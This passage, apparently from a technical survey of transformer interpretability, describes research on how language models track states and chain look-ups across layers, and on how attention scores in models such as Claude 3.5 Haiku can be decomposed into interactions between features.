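The attention patterns fit this account. In the parity-associative models, some heads in early layers attended mainly to odd moves. One did so at 90% of the list lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6%. In the associative models, the strongest attention weights formed a rough tree whose branches connected more distant positions in later layers.

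After about the second layer of a parity-associative model, a probe gave the correct order of three objects a probability of about one third. Three of the six possible orders have each parity, so this is the expected probability if the vector contained only the parity.

Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its design and starting point than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended towards the associative algorithm, and randomly initialized ones towards the parity-associative algorithm. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. Associative models generally handled long lists better. In one experiment that trained models on gradually longer lists, associative models that had seen up to 25 moves could already handle 50, but parity-associative models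 could not.

Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. The patching results show how far information has moved by each layer, and the probes show which states can be read there, but neither shows how the model combines two permutations. They suspect that the model handles the part that remains after parity with a brittle method that may rely on memorization.

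### Where exact tracking ends

Smaller transformers may never get beyond the shortcut on long lists. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained models, mostly with three or four layers, on lists of 100 moves. One model was trained on all the permutations of four objects, which have 24 possible orders. After five million training updates, it reliably tracked the exact order for only the first nine moves. From move 17 on, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. In those cases, it named the correct order only 8.28% of the time, almost exactly the 1 in 12 expected from guessing among the orders with the right parity.

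Zhang and Li found the same kind of result in a task where parity doesn't help. If every move is an even permutation of four objects, the objects can end up in 12 orders, all with the same parity. These orders still fall into three classes of four, and a model can track the class by counting. One model identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact order only 24.98% of the time.

Shuffling the earlier moves barely changed the models' predictions, except at the first few moves. Zhang and Li proved which facts about the final order a model can always determine without using the order of the moves. For all permutations of a row of objects, the only such fact is parity. So on the later part of the list, these models were counting rather than following the process step by step.

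Their small depth probably explains part of the difference from Pythia. If each layer combines two stretches of the list, four layers can cover at most 16 moves. Covering 100 moves takes seven rounds of combining, which fit within Pythia-160M's 12 layers. Having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a model learns one method for all list lengths, though. In experiments with five objects, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found signs that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length.

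The type of training also matters. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every move, which ordinary text almost never does. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to normal language modelling by turning the task into Python sessions, in which commands shuffle variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, got worse quickly as the print statements became rarer, and did not learn the task at all when each command was an arbitrary permutation of five variables. A transformer trained from scratch also failed. A recurrent network of the same size, which updates a stored state as it reads, learned the task in all five runs and also worked on longer sessions. A transformer can therefore learn the merging found in Pythia when training supplies enough intermediate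 states, but this gives little reason to expect the same from a model trained only on text.

### How many layers a chain of look-ups needs

Merging in rounds also works for chains of look-ups. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that repeats the job of an induction head k times. In the text

$$b\;a\;e\;b\;c\;a\;b\;e\;b\;d\;e\;a$$

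the last token is "a", and the token after the previous "a" is "b", at position 7. That is the answer for one look-up. For two, the model goes to that "b", finds the "b" before it at position 4, and outputs the token after that one, which is "c".

This seems to need k steps in a row, but Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can do it in

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, with one head per layer and vectors whose size doesn't depend on k or the length of the text. For k = 8, this is five layers. The first two work as an induction circuit, after which every position knows where one look-up leads. In the third layer, each position visits the place it points to and copies the pointer it finds there, which gives two look-ups. The fourth layer gives four and the fifth eight.

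Trained models followed the formula closely. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on tasks requiring 0 to 16 look-ups in texts of 100 tokens. Four layers were enough for up to 4 look-ups, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof.

Whether a transformer could manage with even fewer layers depends on a conjecture about networks of computers that each have little memory. The conjecture is that such a network needs a number of communication rounds at least proportional to log N to determine whether N points form one ring or two separate rings of half the size. Sanford and colleagues showed that these computers can imitate one transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. If the conjecture is true, and k grows as a fixed power of the text length, no faster than its square root, a transformer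 needs a number of layers proportional to log k unless its vector size times its number of heads grows almost as fast as k.

Chen and colleagues needed no conjecture for their bound, but they had to make the task harder. Each look-up also requires a detail that appears only at the end of the text. For example, the text might first list the mayors of many cities in different years, then say where various people live, and finally ask who was mayor of Sam's city in 1990. The positions in the list of residents can look back at the list of mayors, but they can't prepare an answer because they don't know the year. Preparing one for every possible year would take too much space. With L look-ups of this kind, L + 1 layers are enough, and the model's size then hardly has to grow with the length of the text. With only L layers, the task is impossible if

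$$H\,d\,p \;\le\; n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and n the length of the text.

This proves that one more layer can make a fundamental difference, but it excludes no real model. For two layers and a text of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. Without the causal mask, the model could use later information when processing the list of mayors, and the number of layers would need to grow only with log L.

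The doubling trick probably matters less when the facts are stored in the weights. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with invented people, the number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of steps. To merge "the teacher of the instructor of" before using the name, that model would need the combined answer for all 500 people, whereas in Sanford and colleagues' task each position stores only its own pointer. Yao and colleagues noted in 2025 that it seemed unknown whether Chen and colleagues' bound could extend to their own simpler questions.

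### Objects in boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied models that had learned only from general text and code. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then give up to 12 commands, which add an object to a box ("Put the watch into Box 1"), remove one ("Remove the jar from Box 2") or move one between boxes. The prompt ends with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with most of the detailed work on CodeLlama.

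Tang and colleagues tested two pairs of competing hypotheses. H1 and H2 concern the order of the text, while H3 and H4 concern the order of the layers at the last token.

| Hypothesis | What the model does |
|---|---|
| H1 | keeps an up-to-date record of all the boxes as it reads |
| H2 | gathers information about one box once the question names it |
| H3 | works through the changes to that box one after another across layers |
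| H4 | handles those changes at the same time |

To compare H1 and H2, they trained probes on the vector at the final "the". The global probes predicted which box, if any, held each object. For objects mentioned in the prompt, their accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and their accuracy reached nearly 0.9. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. A third set of probes identified with high accuracy which objects the prompt had mentioned, so the vector did contain information about the objects in other boxes, but that information was not organized by box.

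The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference. Global probes choose between eight answers and local probes between two, and most objects in a prompt are not in the box in question, so a local probe can score well by mostly predicting no. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive predictions were correct. Similar probes did far worse earlier in the text, at the box numbers inside the commands, where they found 29% of the objects that were in the box at that time and 13% of their positive predictions were correct.

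To test H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues looked for earlier states of the box, such as its contents before the last command that affected it. If the model worked through the changes in order, these states should be easiest to read at earlier layers than the final state. But in both CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B, probes read them at about the same layers as the final state, and less accurately. This fits a model that combines all the relevant commands at once. The results therefore favour H2 and H4.

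A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. These probes were linear and each read a single vector, so they could miss a record that the model stores in a more complex form or spreads over several tokens. The models also didn't do the task very well in this setting. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box affected by a single command only 29% of the time. With two worked examples it reached 91%, but the probing experiments didn't include any. The comparison of H3 and H4 used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so poor performance is a less likely explanation there.

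### From the box number to the object

Tang and colleagues then used path patching to find out how CodeLlama retrieves an object someone has put in a box. The 118 relevant heads fall into four groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| D | the earlier mention of the box, early layers | connects the box to the position of its object |
| C | the box number in the question, middle layers | attends to the earlier mention and passes the object's position on |
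| B | the last token, middle layers | attends to the box number in the question and collects that position |
| A | the last token, later layers | attends to the object and raises its logit |

Group B passes on the object's position in the list, not its identity. Tang and colleagues copied the last token's vector into the current prompt from another prompt, which had different objects in a different arrangement. The model then named the object in the current prompt at the position indicated by the other prompt.

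The computation does have an order, because the position must reach the last token before the model can attend to the object. This order of retrieval is unrelated to the order of the commands. The model uses a similar circuit for the opening descriptions, with many of the same heads in groups A and B but few in C and D.

The circuits explain only the first object the model names. When a box contained both an original object and a new one, CodeLlama began with a correct object 91% of the time but gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the new one.

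### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removing an object is harder to study because success means that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a "remove" command. In CodeLlama, the command raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, probably because it made any object a more likely continuation. The removed object gained less than the others, so it fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, it also fell, though by less, when the command and the question were about different boxes.

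The model seems to mark a removed object as gone without recording which box it left. Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could read this from both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" command, and were more accurate at the box number. They then erased the information at one of the two places and let the model continue. Erasing it at the object's name brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not.

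So the model didn't use the more readable of the two signals. If Tang and colleagues had run only the probes, they would probably have concluded that the model ties each removal to a box.

A tag on the object alone works in the original test, where no object appears in two boxes and every command is valid. Tang and colleagues predicted that the tag would fail in three situations the test leaves out, and wrote 300 prompts for each. They counted how often the model wrongly left out the object, then erased the tag in those cases, in the single layer where erasing it worked best.

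| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Corrected by erasing the tag | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Corrected by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command names a box that doesn't hold the object | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The object is removed and then put in a box again | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The prompts with the same object in two boxes are the clearest test. If the hat is in Box 3 and someone says to remove it from Box 0, a reader might reasonably assume the speaker got the number wrong. But if both boxes contain a pill, removing one clearly leaves the other.

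The larger model nearly always recognized that an object had returned, and the 50% in its last column comes from about three prompts. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag helped much less here than in the other situations. Tang and colleagues think the model also has to put the two commands in the right order, which erasing a tag can't do. Even so, this is a stronger test than most circuits have passed, because the mechanism predicted errors that the existing test could not reveal, and changing the mechanism corrected many of them.

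### Why permutations and boxes give different results

The models that Li and colleagues studied merge moves in rounds across the layers, while those that Tang and colleagues studied gather everything at the last token. Tang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the wording of their task. Its commands name the objects, so training may put little pressure on the model to represent each change as it happens.

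These commands hardly require tracking at all, because the last command that names an object gives its current location. If the final mention of the apple is "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1 whatever happened before. A model could therefore solve the task by finding the latest mention of each object, and it could do this for all objects at once, although Tang and colleagues describe the task as fundamentally sequential. No such method works for the cups, because L and R refer to places and each move affects whatever is there.

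The models were also trained differently. Li and colleagues trained theirs on the task itself and corrected them after every move. The box models learned from general text and code, which doesn't reward keeping a complete record of seven boxes that they may never be asked about.

A swap of two boxes is closer to the cups, because the command doesn't name the objects. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested four Gemma and Llama models on prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone swaps the contents. If a model updated its record immediately, the new contents of both boxes should be available right after the swap. Patching the vector at the end of the swap sentence had only a small effect, mostly on the box in the question. Patching the last token before the answer had a much larger effect for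 all the boxes.

Information about the sock also came directly from the sentence that first mentioned it. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models leave the original pairs unchanged and apply the swap when the question comes. On this account, a question about Box R leads to Box S, and from there to the sock. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

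This supports Tang and colleagues' finding that models delay the computation until the question appears. But one relevant swap requires only one step, so it can't show what a model does when it has to combine several. The model could follow them one at a time, merge them in rounds as Pythia did, or fail. Even for models trained on permutations, it isn't settled which method training favours. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) points out that transformers can merge moves in rounds or, for some types of move, use algebraic shortcuts of fixed depth, but it leaves open when training leads to each method.

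### Writing the steps out

These limits apply to a model that must answer immediately. If it first writes out intermediate results, it can read them as tokens in later passes, so the number of steps no longer depends on the number of layers. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can then solve their task in L written steps. For chains of k look-ups, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model must write at least k tokens, unless its size grows with the length of the text. Deeper models can save time by merging look-ups, but a single layer has to do them one at a time.

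*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states this way. The trained model generalizes to much longer chains when the moves are rotations, but poorly when they are arbitrary permutations. In the boxes task, the signal at the box number, which ties a removal to its box, fades as more commands follow. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the contents along the way has the practical benefit of shortening the distance over which this signal has to last.

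## Why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends where it does

CodeLlama can name the object in a box only if its heads attend to the right place in the prompt. Many answers from production models also depend on where heads attend. The first attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one for the Dallas question, showed what heads copied from one position to another but not why they attended where they did. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to break down the attention scores as well.

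### What frozen patterns leave out

To draw an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add error terms for whatever the features get wrong, and they hold the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their recorded values. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum over the edges that lead to it:

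$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from s to t through OV circuits and the residual stream. Tokens and error terms also have edges.

Like the earlier path expansion, this graph freezes attention patterns, but it uses features in place of MLP neurons. It also has no edge for the effect of a word that matters only because it changes where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened when their 18-layer test model completed an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but shows almost no influence from "National" on the output.

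On other prompts, what needs explaining is why the model attends where it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to this answer. The edge is correct but explains very little, because it would be there whatever had made the model attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They concede that this case could count as a step backwards, because earlier methods had already explained induction in two-layer models.

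Researchers still often freeze attention patterns to keep the problem manageable. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in the image generator FLUX.1, treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining what causes them to future work.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before softmax, multiplies one vector by another. If both vectors are sums, the score is a sum over pairs. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which rewrites the vector at position i as

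$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + b + \epsilon_i$$

where $f_m$ is the direction of feature m, $a_{im}$ its activation, b a constant bias and $\epsilon_i$ the reconstruction error. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_m a_{im} f_m + b + \epsilon_i\Big)^{T} W_Q^T W_K \Big(\sum_n a_{jn} f_n + b + \epsilon_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side feature, plus terms that involve the bias or the error:

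$$\frac{a_{im}\,a_{jn}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; f_m^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, f_n$$

The part with the matrices depends only on the model's weights and the two features, so only the activations change from text to text. Kamath and colleagues call the list of these terms, sorted by size, a QK attribution. The formula needs adjustments for some models, such as those that rotate queries and keys according to their positions.

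The terms always add up to the exact score because an error term absorbs everything the features miss. So the explanation is useful only if a few terms between recognizable features make up most of the total.

Kamath and colleagues found such terms when they gave the aunt a second name, so that the text introduces "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue". Suppose the score between the last "Mary" and "Sue" is 7, made up as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

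| Query side | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle | Key side: any name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Most of the score comes from matches along the diagonal. "Mary" matches "token after 'Mary'", as in a textbook induction head, while the two features for aunts and uncles match each other separately. If the head compared only one property, every cell would be a number for its row times a number for its column, so 3.0 × 2.5 would equal 0.1 × 0.2. The products are actually 7.5 and 0.02. In the real model, Kamath and colleagues also saw strong matches and weak cross terms, so these heads make at least two comparisons at once. The bias also interacts with general name features, which gives the heads a constant tendency to attend to names. They say this account is still a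 dramatic oversimplification.

Ameisen and colleagues had expected the number of terms to be a problem. With a hundred active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) provides some evidence that most of them can be ignored. For the features active at two positions in an example text, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other, and the interactions were generally sparse. But one example can't establish how often interactions are this sparse.

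### Finding the heads that matter

A list of reasons why a head attends where it does is useful only if that head affects the answer, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. They call this contribution the head loading.

This is impractical in the original graphs, where an edge can span many layers. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, as in the path expansion. With 12 heads per layer, an edge across eight layers has more than 800 million routes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that even individual edges in such graphs involve dozens of attention components.

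Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by inserting features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then involve several heads of the same layer, but never a chain of heads. For an edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, the part that goes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\; f_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, f_s$$

and each term in the sum is the loading of one head. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the residual stream.

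This arrangement explains the MLPs less well. Transcoder features replace the MLP's calculation, so their effects on each other are linear once the attention patterns are frozen. Features of the residual stream influence each other through the real MLP, which is not linear. The new edges are therefore based on gradients, which describe small changes around one prompt, and they may not hold for other prompts or make sense to a reader. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that place features at the attention layers instead, but in both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

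### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues used both tools to re-examine the sentence about Aunt Sally. A small set of heads carries information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads' attention scores combine two rules of thumb: attend to names of any kind, and attend to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

The second rule works only if the vector at "Sally" already contains the information that this is an aunt's name. An earlier group of heads supplies it by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turning an "Aunt" feature into one for "the last token was 'Aunt'". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

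These are the two steps of the induction circuit in a two-layer model, except that Haiku matches kinds of words as well as exact words. Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position, although it probably matters when a text mentions several people with titles.

The researchers tested their account on heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". They suppressed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the vectors from which these heads computed their keys. The information the heads could copy stayed the same, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is strong evidence for the proposed reason, because the experiment changed only what made the heads attend.

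The experiment required steering roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is due to self-repair, in which later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. More than half of the steering was therefore needed only to stop the rest of the model from compensating. Preventing an answer can require changing many more heads than produce it in a normal run.

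In a French example, attention heads do more than copy. Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", and the original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", carried by a limited number of heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, the model's output shifted towards "petit" and French synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The heads thus attend to an adjective when the context requires an opposite.

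### The answer to a multiple-choice question

Haiku answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph linked the letter "B" in the question to "B" in the answer but did not show how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues had found features that respond to the correct option and suspected that these features guide attention, but could not check this.

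QK attributions confirmed that the heads that carry the answer have high attention scores for positions with "correct answer" features. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interact with features that indicate that the model must now answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens this tendency. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, on the key side only, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

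This leaves open how the model recognizes the correct option. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for the question's topic. Error terms hide the connections between these positions, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further. They explained how the model retrieves an option it has marked as correct, but not how it knows the date.

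### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether it is true that the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

Two sets of heads attend from the color word back to "banana". "Concordance heads" attend when the color fits, and "discordance heads" attend when it doesn't. A yellow feature on the query side and a banana feature on the key side together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. Pairing a red feature with the banana feature has the opposite effects. The concordance heads then write features for plausible properties of things, which lead to "Yes", and the discordance heads write features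 for discordant statements, which lead to "No".

In this case, a graph with frozen attention patterns is puzzling as well as incomplete. On both prompts, the decisive features receive their input from similar, mostly generic features at "banana". Those inputs don't explain why one prompt leads to "plausible" and the other to "discordant", because the difference is in which heads attend.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the prompt about a yellow banana. They suppressed one yellow feature and added one red feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer, and scaling several together strengthened the effect.

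Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if every aspect fits, so one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

The same heads seem to check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model matches a feature for numbers five apart with the "5" in the sum. Replacing the "5" with a "6" changes the sign of the contributions. Here, too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first calculates 18 + 5. Their features may have missed such a calculation, and two kinds of question are little evidence for a general claim about how Haiku checks facts. But another finding supports their account without relying on the features. The eigenvalues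 of the matrix that compares queries with keys are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, which is expected if the concordance heads respond to matches and the discordance heads to mismatches.

A step-by-step explanation would have seemed natural for these questions, but a comparison of two positions fits the evidence better.

### Scores without the competition

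QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but where the head attends also depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Sue" has a score of 7, it gets 95% of the attention when the only other token has a score of 4, but only 12% when that token has a score of 9, even though every term in the score for "Sue" is the same.

A large term can also have no effect on where the head attends. Leaving normalization aside, any term that involves the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so it cancels in the softmax. Terms from a key-side feature that is equally active at every position cancel too. Someone who reads only the largest terms for the attended position could mistake such a term for the reason the head attends there.

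Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but a researcher has to look through them by hand to find out why a head didn't attend to other positions. Franco and colleagues, working with models of up to 2 billion parameters, deal with the competition between positions more directly because their method works on the softmax weight itself. When it tests a signal on the key side, it removes that signal from all the competing positions too, so anything they share with the attended token gets little credit. But the method uses directions from each head's weights instead of trained features, and these directions are harder to label.

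### What the same heads do on other texts

Tracing a head on one prompt also doesn't show what it does on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts and lists the feature pairs behind any chosen connection. They used it to study several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An earlier study had identified one of these heads as part of a mechanism that measures the length of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that the head has three unrelated behaviours:

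| Text | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | a line break | the previous line break |
| Years, such as 1776 | "776" | "1" |
| Long words, such as "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three cases, so the cases are unlikely to be versions of one general behaviour. A label based only on the line-length task would have been wrong about most of the head's other behaviour.

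The years also show a limit of feature pairs. In individual examples, the score came from a match between "1" and the three digits after it, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attributions had not predicted this cutoff, because they explained each example without providing a rule for new ones.

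Luger and colleagues also looked at the texts that most activated the head that selects multiple-choice answers, and none contained a multiple-choice question. On sentiment labels and dialogues, the head matched different pairs of features in a similar way: the query indicated that the model was about to repeat some content, and the key marked that content as relevant. The "correct answer” feature and other features for relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix moves them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad behaviour, of which multiple choice is a special case. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

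### Countries, cities and the word "a"

Another head often attends between places and people. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić is the one who played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

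They then compared the queries for countries with the keys for cities, after subtracting the average of each. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

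The head attends to the foreign city because the other four have low scores. The foreign city's own match with the country adds almost nothing to its score. Explaining that score alone would miss the reason for the choice, because attention depends on how the positions' scores compare.

The rule covers only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In one story, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The story was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned "chikumbuso", a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written the Zambia features at "a".

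When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A mismatch between countries therefore increases the attention, as in the sentences about cities. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must also contribute.

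The connection from "Ivory" to "a" makes sense only when you consider a third word, which the earlier head connected to "a" by K-composition. The connection looks like noise on a map of attention between tokens.

Luger and colleagues looked at one connection at a time, so they could not see behaviour that depends on several keys at once. For example, a head could attend to key A if it is present and otherwise to key B, by giving A a higher score. They don't know how common this is.

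### Starting from a known property

All these explanations depend on the quality of the trained features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without trained features, but researchers have to choose a property in advance. Lee and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

Suppose the property is an item's category, and the prompt lists fruits, animals and vehicles before asking for the fruits. Some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the items in the requested category. Lee and colleagues take the head's query q there, its keys $k^+$ for items in that category and its keys $k^-$ for the others. Over many prompts, they calculate

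$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-T}\big]$$

Each average is a table of how every number in the query tends to combine with every number in the key. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the matching and non-matching items have in common. Singular value decomposition then extracts the directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

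Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads that had to find an item by two hidden properties. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them properly.

In Llama, each of five categories needed only one direction. To check that the head uses these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of the keys along them between, for example, a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved with the swapped parts, far more than when they swapped five random directions, but some did not. The head must therefore also use properties that the five directions don't capture.

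Another experiment used prompts that assign nine objects to boxes and ask where one of them is. The heads that find the right box use the object's place in the list, which takes up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which takes up nine or ten. Swapping either one between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. This adds to the finding that CodeLlama passes on an object's position in the list, since identity matters here as well.

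The two kinds of information can also divide up a score. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, it splits in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}$$

In one example, identity contributed more to the attention score than order did, though this may be because identity has more dimensions. Part of the score remained unexplained. Splitting the score also showed that identity and order each wrongly favoured a different box, which is easy to miss in the final attention weights.

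This method uses thousands of prompts, so its results describe a head's general behavior on a task better than QK attributions from a single graph can. But it can only detect what researchers have thought to test for. Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to recall the color of a banana and instead discovered the discordance heads. A contrast designed to test their expectation would probably have missed these heads.

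### Behaviour spread over several heads

The experiments on Haiku describe heads one by one, even when dozens of them act together. If the heads of a layer share a behaviour, a single head may not be the right unit to explain. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multitoken transcoders to look for evidence of such sharing in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic.

A multitoken transcoder replaces an attention layer with features that can move between positions. An encoder calculates how active each feature is at every position. Each feature then moves to other positions according to its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, for instance 0.6 of one head's pattern plus 0.4 of another's. A decoder writes the result to the residual stream. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. Many had clear roles, such as attending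 to whatever breaks a repeating pattern.

When every feature was restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and these more often attended between words with no obvious relation. Something similar seems to happen across layers, where a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two layers with induction heads needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Both results suggest that heads perform computations jointly. This evidence is indirect because it compares how compactly two designs can imitate a layer, and training difficulties can affect the comparison. Multitoken transcoders also take the original attention patterns as given, so they can't explain where those patterns come from.

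In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained new patterns. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 simpler units, with 64 active at any token. About a quarter of these units correspond to several of the original heads. One of them predicts "you" when an earlier "you" followed the same word, as in "thank you", and draws almost equally on two heads.

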